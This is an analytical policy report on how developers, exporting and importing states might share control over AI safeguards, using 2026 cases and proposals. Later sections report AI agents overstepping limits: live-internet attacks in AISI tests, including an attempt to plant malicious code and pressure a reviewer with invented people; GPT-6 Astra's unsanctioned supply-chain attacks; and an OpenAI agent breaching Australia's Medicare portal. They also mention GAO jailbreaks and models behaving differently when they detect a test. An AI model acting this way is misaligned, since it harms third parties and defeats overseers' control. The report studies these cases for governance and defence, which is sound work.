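His argument is strongest for software that only India uses. When an American company uses Mythos to find a flaw in a widely used operating system and the vendor repairs it, Indian hospitals benefit too. But American banks are unlikely to check an Indian state's land registry for flaws, so Indian defenders have to do it themselves.

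European officials had been asking about Mythos since the spring. By May, the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access, while OpenAI had offered it GPT-5.5 Cyber unprompted, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission's spokesperson wouldn't say whether it had formally requested Mythos, and gave no details when a journalist asked how it would keep such a model secure. An agency that wants a less restricted model should be able to explain how it would secure it, since a thief could use it for attacks.

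Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to have the AI model Mythos, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană cere acces la Inteligenţa Artificială avansată*. Some American banks already had it. The fairness argument is reasonable for banks that face the same attackers, but giving more institutions the model also gives more people the chance to misuse it. Preventing misuse therefore depends on careful vetting, which makes universal access harder.

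Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, based her case on cost in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*. She explained that advanced AI can create exploits in minutes or hours, while a major vulnerability can sell for more than €1 million on the grey market. If AI makes attacks cheap, defenders who still work by hand will fall behind. In its July action plan, the EU seeks regular arrangements for secure access to advanced models, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

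Allies also worry, though they seldom say so as openly, that a foreign intelligence service can search their networks for flaws with a tool their own defenders lack. A European government can worry about this without thinking Washington hostile. Stanciuc reports that American agencies have tested Mythos for digital espionage as well as defence, and that in one government test it found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours.

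After the June suspension, reliability became a separate complaint. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament who once worked for Meta, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Within a week of the directive, more than 100 American and allied cyber experts signed a letter asking Washington to lift it. Critics argued that the restriction weakened the allies' common defence.

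In these statements, the governments asked developers and Washington to admit them to a restricted tier, but none claimed the right to decide what that tier should block. India's cyber agency got a Mythos model in the autumn, but others set the terms.

### Protection from one's own government

All this assumes that a government wants what is good for its people, but it might want a safeguard removed so that it can spy on them. In October 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for tracking the movements of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and others the police considered high-risk.

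A test of whether a country is democratic, like Modi's, would exclude China but not every government that spies on its critics. Poland bought Pegasus, phone-hacking software that its Israeli maker sells to governments for use against criminals and terrorists. Justice Minister Adam Bodnar reported in 2024 that Polish services had used it on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. One target was Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the opposition's election campaign in 2019. Poland was an EU member throughout. Voters removed that government in 2023 and the next one opened investigations, so accountability eventually worked, but too late to protect Brejza's campaign.

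The argument for letting the importing state decide relies on people being able to remove a government that decides badly. Spying on critics also undermines this argument, because people can't easily remove a government if they are afraid to criticise it or if it reads the opposition's messages. A government therefore can't cite its accountability to the public to justify gaining a power that would weaken that accountability.

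Censorship is harder for a developer to prevent, because a censor usually wants stricter safeguards. In February 2024, Google's Gemini answered a question about whether Modi was a fascist by saying that some experts had described his policies as fascist. India's deputy technology minister said the answer broke Indian law. A week later, the ministry told companies to get its permission before offering unreliable AI models to the public, though it dropped this requirement within two weeks. A government that wants a chatbot to avoid a subject can do this by regulating its own market, and the developer can either tell users that it has left something out or leave the country.

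Domestic law may protect people from both kinds of abuse. The EU AI Act restricts governments as well as companies, and bans some practices, such as unfairly scoring people on their social behaviour. But it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and Korea's Act has a similar exemption, so a security ministry can fall outside the law. If the country's other laws or its courts are also weak, a refusal that a foreign company trained into the model may be one of the few protections left.

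### Two requests

The cyber agency of a small democracy might ask Anthropic to let forty of its analysts use Mythos 5.2 with fewer blocks. The analysts would write exploits for the control software in the country's waterworks to find out which flaws are urgent.

The agency has a good claim to be heard. It is legally responsible for the waterworks, and the people who drink the water would suffer from both an attack and a slow repair. It can judge the harm from a false positive better than Anthropic can, because it knows the effects of a day's delay. Since it has vetted the analysts, nearly everything a classifier blocks would be harmless.

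The importing state is worse placed to judge the harm from a leak, because an exploit for a pump controller may also work on the same pump in another country, and its authority doesn't extend to that risk. Anthropic could reasonably agree on conditions, for example that only named analysts use the model, that they test only systems their agency protects, and that an independent domestic body reads the logs.

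The developer and the government need to agree on permitted tasks as well as permitted users, because an approved agency may both defend systems and spy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. Writing exploits can help such an organisation repair a water pump or break into a journalist's phone.

The same country's security ministry might ask OpenAI for a service that matches critics' anonymous accounts to their names, maps their contacts and predicts who will attend the next protest. If the country has a law against insulting the state, the ministry could call the request lawful.

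Like the agency, the ministry needs the developer's consent, but its authority over its own people doesn't justify the request. The critics it wants to track are part of the public it is supposed to answer to. Even if most voters approved of the tracking, the critics would have a strong claim against it, because a majority's right to govern depends partly on the minority's freedom to change the majority's mind. OpenAI should refuse, as its red-line principles on persecution and mass surveillance imply.

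A real ministry would probably say it was monitoring violent extremists, and a few of the people on its list might be violent. OpenAI would struggle to check the list from abroad, but it could ask whether an independent court had issued a warrant for each person. This would let it help investigate a genuine bomb plot while refusing to search for everyone who dislikes the president. OpenAI would sometimes get the answer wrong, and an honest police force might lose help it needed. A dishonest ministry might download an open-weight model, remove its refusals and use that instead.

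## The case for deciding jointly

The argument for a joint decision is that no party has all the knowledge and authority needed to decide alone. The developer knows the model, the exporting state can legally forbid its supply, and the importing state has authority over its local use. A party that decides alone also tends to undercount harm to people it doesn't answer to. If a foreign water agency used an Anthropic model to write exploits, for example, other countries with the same pumps would share the risk of a leak.

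The earlier example of a classifier with three settings shows the effect of this undercounting. The looser, middle and stricter settings were best when one missed harmful request did 100, 1,000 and 10,000 times as much damage as one false positive. Suppose a missed request does as much damage as 100 false positives in the importing state and another 900 abroad. An importing state that counts only its own losses chooses the looser setting, although the middle setting is best because the total damage is 1,000 times that of a false positive. Now suppose the exporting state counts all the damage from attacks but gives a foreigner's blocked request a tenth of its real weight. It acts as if the ratio were 10,000 and chooses the stricter setting. Both governments choose the wrong setting even though they understand the technology and act in good faith.

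A joint decision may still go wrong, because a powerful party can get its way in the talks. But at least one party has a reason to object to each kind of error.

Developers have endorsed parts of this idea. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told G7 leaders in June that "the citizens of the free world make the rules", according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access to Anthropic's*. On 4 December, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended King Charles III's launch of a set of AI principles. One principle is that developers and those who deploy their models "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). A ministry that runs an American model is a deployer, so it would share that responsibility. However, the principles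 are not meant to shape regulation.

### The "trusted partners" scheme

After the June directive barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, G7 delegates discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. Three diplomatic sources described the talks, held mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron said the next day that he expected progress within weeks. He argued that wider access was in Washington's interest, since nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment.

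Partners would have had to accept conditions of use and oversight acceptable to Washington, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*. The scheme would therefore have shared access to the models but left the decision about safeguards with Washington. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted partners "included in the process" so that countries would apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed", according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

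No public agreement followed. The G7's joint statement only assigned officials to study frontier AI's effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs. Ten days after the first reports, Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" for more than 100 American organisations. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that OpenAI used it the same day for the first users of GPT-5.6, whose participation the company had shared with the government. By September, the idea of exempting allies had become a White House "trusted partner" programme that mostly served American companies. It gave companies early access to new models, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described widespread uncertainty about it.

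### The British plan for the G20

Andy Burnham, who became British prime minister in July, has a more ambitious plan. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of the world's largest economies to seek "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. His model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups drew up principles for each country to carry out, as ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) recounts. He also said elected governments should make the fundamental decisions about AI.

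On 30 November Burnham named the intended agreement the "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four guardrails:

- people can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

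Britain's AISI is to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Florida in December. Leaders would agree the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

These guardrails would give governments common ways to check on developers, but they don't settle who chooses a classifier's threshold or which foreign agencies may use a less restricted model. If each country carries out the principles itself, American developers would still answer mainly to the US government.

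Washington has also been pushing the G20 in the opposite direction. On 1 September, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* that a White House official said the US would press members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. That month, G20 representatives unanimously endorsed the American "Carolina Principles", non-binding guidelines that advise against creating new AI regulators. Leaders are due to adopt them in December, according to Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Burnham's plan could be consistent with these guidelines if existing national bodies carried it out, but a new international agency would contradict them.

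Burnham now speaks of a "coalition of the willing". Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying Politico, describes how hard it is to reconcile American reservations with Chinese ambitions. A coalition could go ahead without either country, but their laws govern most frontier developers.

### Priority for the Five Eyes

The Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) share intelligence. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wants these allies to have priority access. According to HeadTopics, she argues that the United States relies on them and should build a unified "Western stack" of software with them. The Five Eyes are a sensible place to start, because their governments already trust one another with secrets and have experience vetting people. But priority access would not necessarily give an allied agency any say over what the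 model refuses.

A discussion draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released in June takes a similar approach to standards. It would have two US government bodies form coalitions with "like-minded governments" and promote American standards abroad, excluding China, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Allies would help spread standards that Americans had developed.

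Trahan's ideas may do better in the next Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. President Trump could still veto a bill, though Trahan thinks the administration's position might shift.

### Hassabis's standards body

In July, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, published the most detailed industry plan. He wants an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices stockbrokers under government oversight. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* sets out how it would work. AI developers would fund the body, and independent technical experts would hold most of the board's seats, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. Developers would at first submit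 frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model from any country would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States.

The body would also choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model, according to Hindustan Times' *'Future is not yet written'*. It would test models for cyber and biological dangers, and for whether they deceive people or try to get round their safeguards. Developers would still design the safeguards, but the safeguards would have to pass these tests. The published outline concentrates on danger, so it gives the body little reason to notice when a classifier blocks harmless questions in a Kenyan clinic.

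Hassabis told The Economist that if America moved alone, the rest of the world would sign up to its system. He may be right, since a developer that has changed a model to pass the American test is unlikely to build another version for a small market. But countries that join later adopt tests that others wrote. Hassabis also hasn't explained how the body would get Chinese developers to submit models they don't sell in America.

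The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the plan, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration might soon agree on something like FINRA. Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year, but there's no public sign of it yet. The September White House accord instead has each company hire its own outside auditor.

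### Designs borrowed from nuclear treaties

Academic designs give other countries a larger formal role. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) begins with national regulators that can require more tests or stronger protections before a developer releases a model. An International AI Agency would make these national systems consistent and monitor them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear sites. It would also promote research and shared access to the benefits of AI.

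A treaty on chips would give countries a reason to comply. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Under Belfield's chip treaty, a state could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. He thinks this is practical because few companies make the chips. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three manufacturers worldwide, compared with between 6 and 59 for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control.

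The incentive works best on a country that wants to train its own models or run them at scale. A health ministry that sends requests to Fable 5 over the internet doesn't need to import any chips, so it has little to fear from the treaty and gains little bargaining power from it. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, in partnership with companies. That would give the partner governments, but no others, a role in developing the model, which none of the 2026 proposals offers.

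Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and no government is known to have adopted his full design. The design also assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous computing power.

The table compares the proposals on who would hold the decision. Some entries are inferences, because the proposals often leave this open.

| Proposal | Who would set the safeguards | Who could veto a change | Who would be left out |
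|---|---|---|---|
| "Trusted partners" | Developer, on terms Washington accepts | United States | Anyone Washington doesn't approve |
| Manchester Compact | Developers, under principles that governments agree and apply at home | Any G20 member while the principles need consensus; afterwards mainly each developer's home state | Most states outside the G20 |
| Five Eyes priority | Developer and United States | United States | Every foreign country except four |
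| Hassabis's standards body | Developer, to pass the body's tests | The body, once its tests are compulsory | Foreign governments, which have no promised seat |
| Belfield's agency and chip treaty | National regulators, to the agency's standards | The agency, by refusing certification, and the chip-exporting states | States without a certified system |

### One way to divide the authority

None of these proposals includes a way to share control over both the minimum and the exceptions to it. The arrangement below, constructed for this report, combines parts of the proposals with OpenAI's red-line principles and the conditions suggested earlier for the water agency. No government or company is known to have proposed it as a whole, and the numbers are only illustrative.

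Member governments and developers would first agree on minimum safeguards that no one may lower alone. These would cover dangers that cross borders, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on power grids, and abuses that no government should be able to buy help with, such as persecution. Members would define the minimum by results, so developers could choose how to meet it. For example, a public model might have to block 99% of a secret set of attack requests. Lowering the minimum would require the consent of the developer, the exporting state and two-thirds of the importing members.

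In an emergency, the developer or the exporting state could tighten safeguards for everyone immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless members confirmed it, and the developer would have to publish how many more harmless requests the tighter safeguards blocked. Members could then weigh the risk of missing harmful requests against the risk of blocking harmless ones. Nobody outside Anthropic could do this when Fable 5 returned with a tighter classifier in July.

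Each importing state could add restrictions within its own territory without seeking permission, as long as users were told that something was unavailable. But a local law that disabled part of the minimum safeguards, for instance by banning the records needed to monitor misuse, would count as lowering the minimum.

Access tiers with fewer restrictions would have published criteria. To qualify, an agency would name its users and the systems they may test, show that it can keep the model secure, and let an independent domestic body read the logs. The developer would answer within 30 days and give reasons, and would have to supply any agency that qualified, so that access did not depend on the developer's goodwill. The exporting state could object only on listed security grounds, so it could not withhold a model to win a trade concession. If the state's evidence was secret, it would show the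 evidence to three security-cleared reviewers, one of its own and two from other members, none from the applicant's country. An agency would get 14 days' notice before losing access, except in an emergency, and could appeal to the same reviewers, who would have ten days to rule.

Under these rules, Washington could still have ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 on 12 June. A foreign agency already approved for Mythos 5 would probably have kept its access, because a jailbreak of the public version is no reason to distrust a vetted user. If foreign users of Fable 5 had appealed at once, the panel would have ruled by 22 June, eight days before the controls ended. But it might have ruled on limited evidence, because Anthropic didn't publish its full comparison with other models until 30 June. The classifier that Anthropic introduced on 1 July would have needed the members' approval by the end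 of July.

### Models change faster than agreements

Anthropic released new versions of its strongest model in June, September and November. At that pace it will release about five more before leaders meet in Manchester, and a standard written for Fable 5.2 could be useless by then. Burnham conceded that the world can't wait for the 2027 summit, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*.

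Governments can avoid part of this problem by agreeing on results and procedures. A developer could then retrain a classifier every week without asking permission, as long as it still met the agreed minimum. The G20 can also move quickly when its members want the same thing, as they did on the Carolina Principles, although those principles are not binding.

Someone still has to update the tests as models and attacks change. Members would probably leave that to technical experts, as Hassabis suggests, and the experts would then make many of the choices that governments had meant to share. Publishing the tests' error rates and requiring members to vote on the list of forbidden harms would leave governments some control, but not all of it.

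### Why Washington would agree

The United States already has most of the power that a joint system would share out. The Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). It would be hard to persuade any administration to accept an appeals panel with two foreign members.

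Macron's commercial argument is the best reply. Five Democratic senators made a similar case in August, warning that an unpredictable "black-box" process could push companies and governments towards Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They asked for a public process set in law. The administration has some reason to listen, because it is trying to sell American AI abroad.

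Washington has also given way to an ally before. In October it dropped its request that developers withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports, citing the *Telegraph*. Britain's AI minister had lobbied for the change, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. But Washington restored this access as a favour and can withdraw it again.

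In November the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Such pacts help Washington control who gets the technology, whereas a joint minimum for safeguards would limit its own freedom.

The United States is most likely to accept published criteria, notice and reasons. Congress could require them by statute, without a treaty, and American companies would benefit too. The United States is much less likely to accept a foreign vote on the minimum safeguards while it leads in AI.

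### Countries outside the club

A Five Eyes scheme would help four foreign countries but leave most importing states as dependent as before. Even the G20 has only 19 member countries, plus the European Union and the African Union. Al Majalla warns that conditional access would also rank the allies, giving some broad access and others little or none.

A small group may still be the only one that can agree soon, and it can admit others later. Published criteria matter more to outsiders than to close allies, who can contact US officials directly. If the criteria applied to any agency that met them, Kenya's cyber defenders could qualify without their government joining an alliance. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which could help a small state prepare an application.

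But members could write criteria that only rich countries can meet, such as having an expensive secure facility or a long record of sharing intelligence. Giving non-members some of the votes on the criteria would reduce that risk, though it would make agreement slower. Without votes, non-members would still benefit from minimum safeguards that developers built into every copy they serve, but would have no more say over those safeguards than they have now.

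## Whether weaker safeguards in one country endanger others

A state can reasonably decide on a safeguard by itself if nearly everyone a bad choice would harm lives there. This is true of most political and cultural content and some surveillance, but not of cyberattacks, which routinely cross borders. Contagious biological weapons could also harm people in other countries, though there is much less evidence that current models would help someone make one.

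| Type of use | Likely victims | Where they live | Evidence of harm across borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Organisations with vulnerable systems, and people who rely on them | Anywhere with an internet connection | Strong on what models can do; a few real incidents, mostly minor |
| Biological weapons | Anyone a contagious pathogen reaches | Potentially everywhere | Weak and mixed |
| Chemical weapons | People near the release | Usually one country, which may not be the attacker's | Weak |
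| Surveillance | Critics, minorities, journalists | Mostly the country doing the spying, plus exiles and foreign targets | Documented attempts, but no measure of what the models added |
| Political and cultural content | Users and voters | Mostly the country that set the rule | Good on persuasion in experiments; weak on campaigns aimed abroad |

A looser safeguard in one country can harm another in three ways. An approved user may turn the model on foreigners, a thief may take over an approved account, or the model may attack outsiders without being told to. For the first two, the danger depends on what the attacker could have used instead:

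*extra harm abroad = attempts × (chance of success with the less restricted model − chance with the best alternative) × damage abroad per success*

If a downloadable model would do the job equally well, the difference in the brackets is zero and the looser safeguard adds no risk. Anthropic made a similar argument about the June jailbreak, showing that weaker models could reproduce the results.

### What an attacker could do with the safeguards off

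Britain's AISI has measured part of this difference with The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. AISI also described the network as small and weakly defended, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

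AISI therefore built a harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The results, published on 1 December, proved this wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

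A real attacker would face obstacles that these models did not. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and one of the network's standard protections, and no security team was watching. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error also put the models further inside the network than AISI intended, though still without login details. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But AISI thinks the models' abilities probably exceed what it measured.

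Other tests of GPT-6 Astra had similar results, though they differed on the hardest targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, found that offensive use could threaten real systems but reported no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk, partly because it had found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to gain full control.

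These results would matter less to other countries if anyone could download an equally capable model. In July, AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the newer figure also holds for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, downloadable models will match it between January and April 2027. Strict safeguards on Astra would then have given defenders everywhere a few months to repair flaws. A single country could take away this benefit from the others by letting attackers use the model early. But the case for restricting any particular model weakens as open-weight models catch up.

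Attackers may not need a country with looser rules. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They bypassed the safeguards of each in less than 12 hours and got information that would help with a bombing or an attack on the power grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The office acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical conclusions. Its investigators also obtained only information for plans, which is much less than a model carrying out a whole intrusion by itself.

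Real attacks have so far added little to this evidence. In late November, an AI-assisted attack took down many of the British benefits department's online services for days. The government had not named the attacker by 1 December, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Until investigators identify the attacker, the model and how the attacker got access to it, no one can tell whether stricter safeguards in another country would have helped.

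### Attacks that nobody ordered

The third way, in which the model attacks outsiders on its own, does not require a malicious user. This happened in July during one of AISI's tests. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to see the models' full abilities and left internet access on so that the agents could download tools.

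According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs went beyond the simulation and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5, which was used in 43 of the runs, took 17 of these actions. The other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the volunteer reviewing it, who refused. AISI noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. It has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

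This is close to what an exporting state fears from looser safeguards abroad. A trusted agency of an allied government had American models without the usual classifiers, and the models targeted people who had no part in the arrangement. Because open-source software has users in many countries, a successful attack could have spread well beyond Britain.

The set-up explains much of what the agents did. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task by permitted means. AISI had named the simulated networks that the agents could attack but, as OpenAI points out, had not told them how they could use the open internet. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" because the agents had open internet access and no classifiers were in place. He is probably right, but a cyber agency with an exemption might well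 work under the same two conditions. AISI can't tell when the agents understood that their targets were real, or how often they would behave this way elsewhere.

AISI then studied the problem in a simulation, where no agent could reach a real target. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI gave the model a security test and watched for supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that the victim uses. With its classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems. It often requested permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its judgement,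 and sometimes treated that as approval.

AISI had chosen circumstances likely to bring the behaviour out, and a model that recognises a simulation may act differently in it, so the result doesn't show that nearly a third of Astra's real tasks would end this way. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. Both findings could be correct, because OpenAI summarised many kinds of test and AISI examined one kind of failure. Rare, severe failures matter more to a neighbouring country than the average result does.

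Classifiers are also only one of the protections missing from these tests. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* explains that the company's models broke into outside organisations after a testing partner mistakenly connected them to the internet. Those models also ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, but a proper barrier between the test and the internet would have contained them. A country could therefore run a model without classifiers and still protect its neighbours reasonably well if it controlled the network and monitored the model as it worked. AISI is now adding both measures to its tests.

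### The breach of an Australian portal

Australia had no part in choosing the safeguards on the OpenAI agent that entered one of its government systems in June. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and OpenAI had given it the harmless task of researching medical spending. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs these events from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

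The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent opened patient records, obtained passwords or kept its access. The delay was more worrying. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, but told the Australian government only on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email a day and a half later. It took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

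OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The company confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not written to the agency. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports him as saying that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that this had let it warn New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours.

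In this case the weak safeguards were inside an American company, and Australia, the affected ally, could neither set nor inspect them. Debates about export controls, by contrast, usually concern foreign users with too few restrictions. If harm across borders gives the United States a claim over safeguards abroad, it gives Australia a similar claim over safeguards in American laboratories.

The parliamentary committee sent the prime minister its early advice on 12 October. It found that the breach showed the need for robust safeguards to protect Australian data, and recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*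 (2026). That condition gives Australia no leverage over a company that trains its models elsewhere.

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations from a separate review by government departments. They include considering compulsory, time-limited reporting of incidents and a new criminal offence of failing to prevent them. The government published the recommendations but not the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also promised a regulator that could test models and penalise companies, under a law he plans to introduce in 2027.

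None of this binds OpenAI yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) says the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date for reporting. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent had broken no current Australian law, and the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Britain has similar gaps. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says British regulation lacks, among other things, controls on training and on the internal use of models.

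### What strict safeguards cost defenders

Strict safeguards can also harm people abroad by slowing down their defenders. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with American frontier models but ran into their guardrails. It used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). A foreign ministry could easily have the same trouble, and could find it harder than an American company like Hugging Face to get an exemption.

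The published figures don't measure how often safeguards block defenders. At Fable 5's launch, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to the weaker model, but security staff are a small group whose requests often look like attacks. If they accounted for 2% of sessions and half of those sessions included a block, this would add only one percentage point to the overall figure. Anthropic's later reductions of about 60% in cybersecurity blocks are relative changes, so they don't give the rate for defenders either.

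Not every defender needs such a model. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the *Policy Advisory* from Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework treats frontier AI as a reason to fix known weaknesses and old systems, and tells government bodies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected". This is sensible advice for an agency that is years behind on updates, but less helpful to a team that has to examine software nobody else uses or work out overnight what an intruder did. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries, including Australia's, still call AI a vital tool for defending networks, according to Cyber Daily.

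False positives do more harm when defenders have less time to respond. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that attackers once took about two and a half years to exploit a vulnerability after its discovery, and now take about ten hours. Even if his figures are only roughly right, a defender who spends a day getting round a classifier may be too late. A country that insists on strict safeguards everywhere should therefore count some successful attacks abroad among the harms of those safeguards.

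### Biological and chemical weapons

Contagious biological weapons give other countries the strongest reason to object to one country's weak safeguards, because an engineered virus could spread worldwide from wherever someone released it. A chemical weapon mostly harms people nearby, though an attacker can carry it across a border. It is unclear how much a model would help an attacker with either kind of weapon.

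The best direct evidence is a randomized trial from the summer of 2025, in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks of the kind needed for work with viruses. One group could use the AI models of the time, and the other had only the internet. On the main outcome, about 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, and the difference was not significant.

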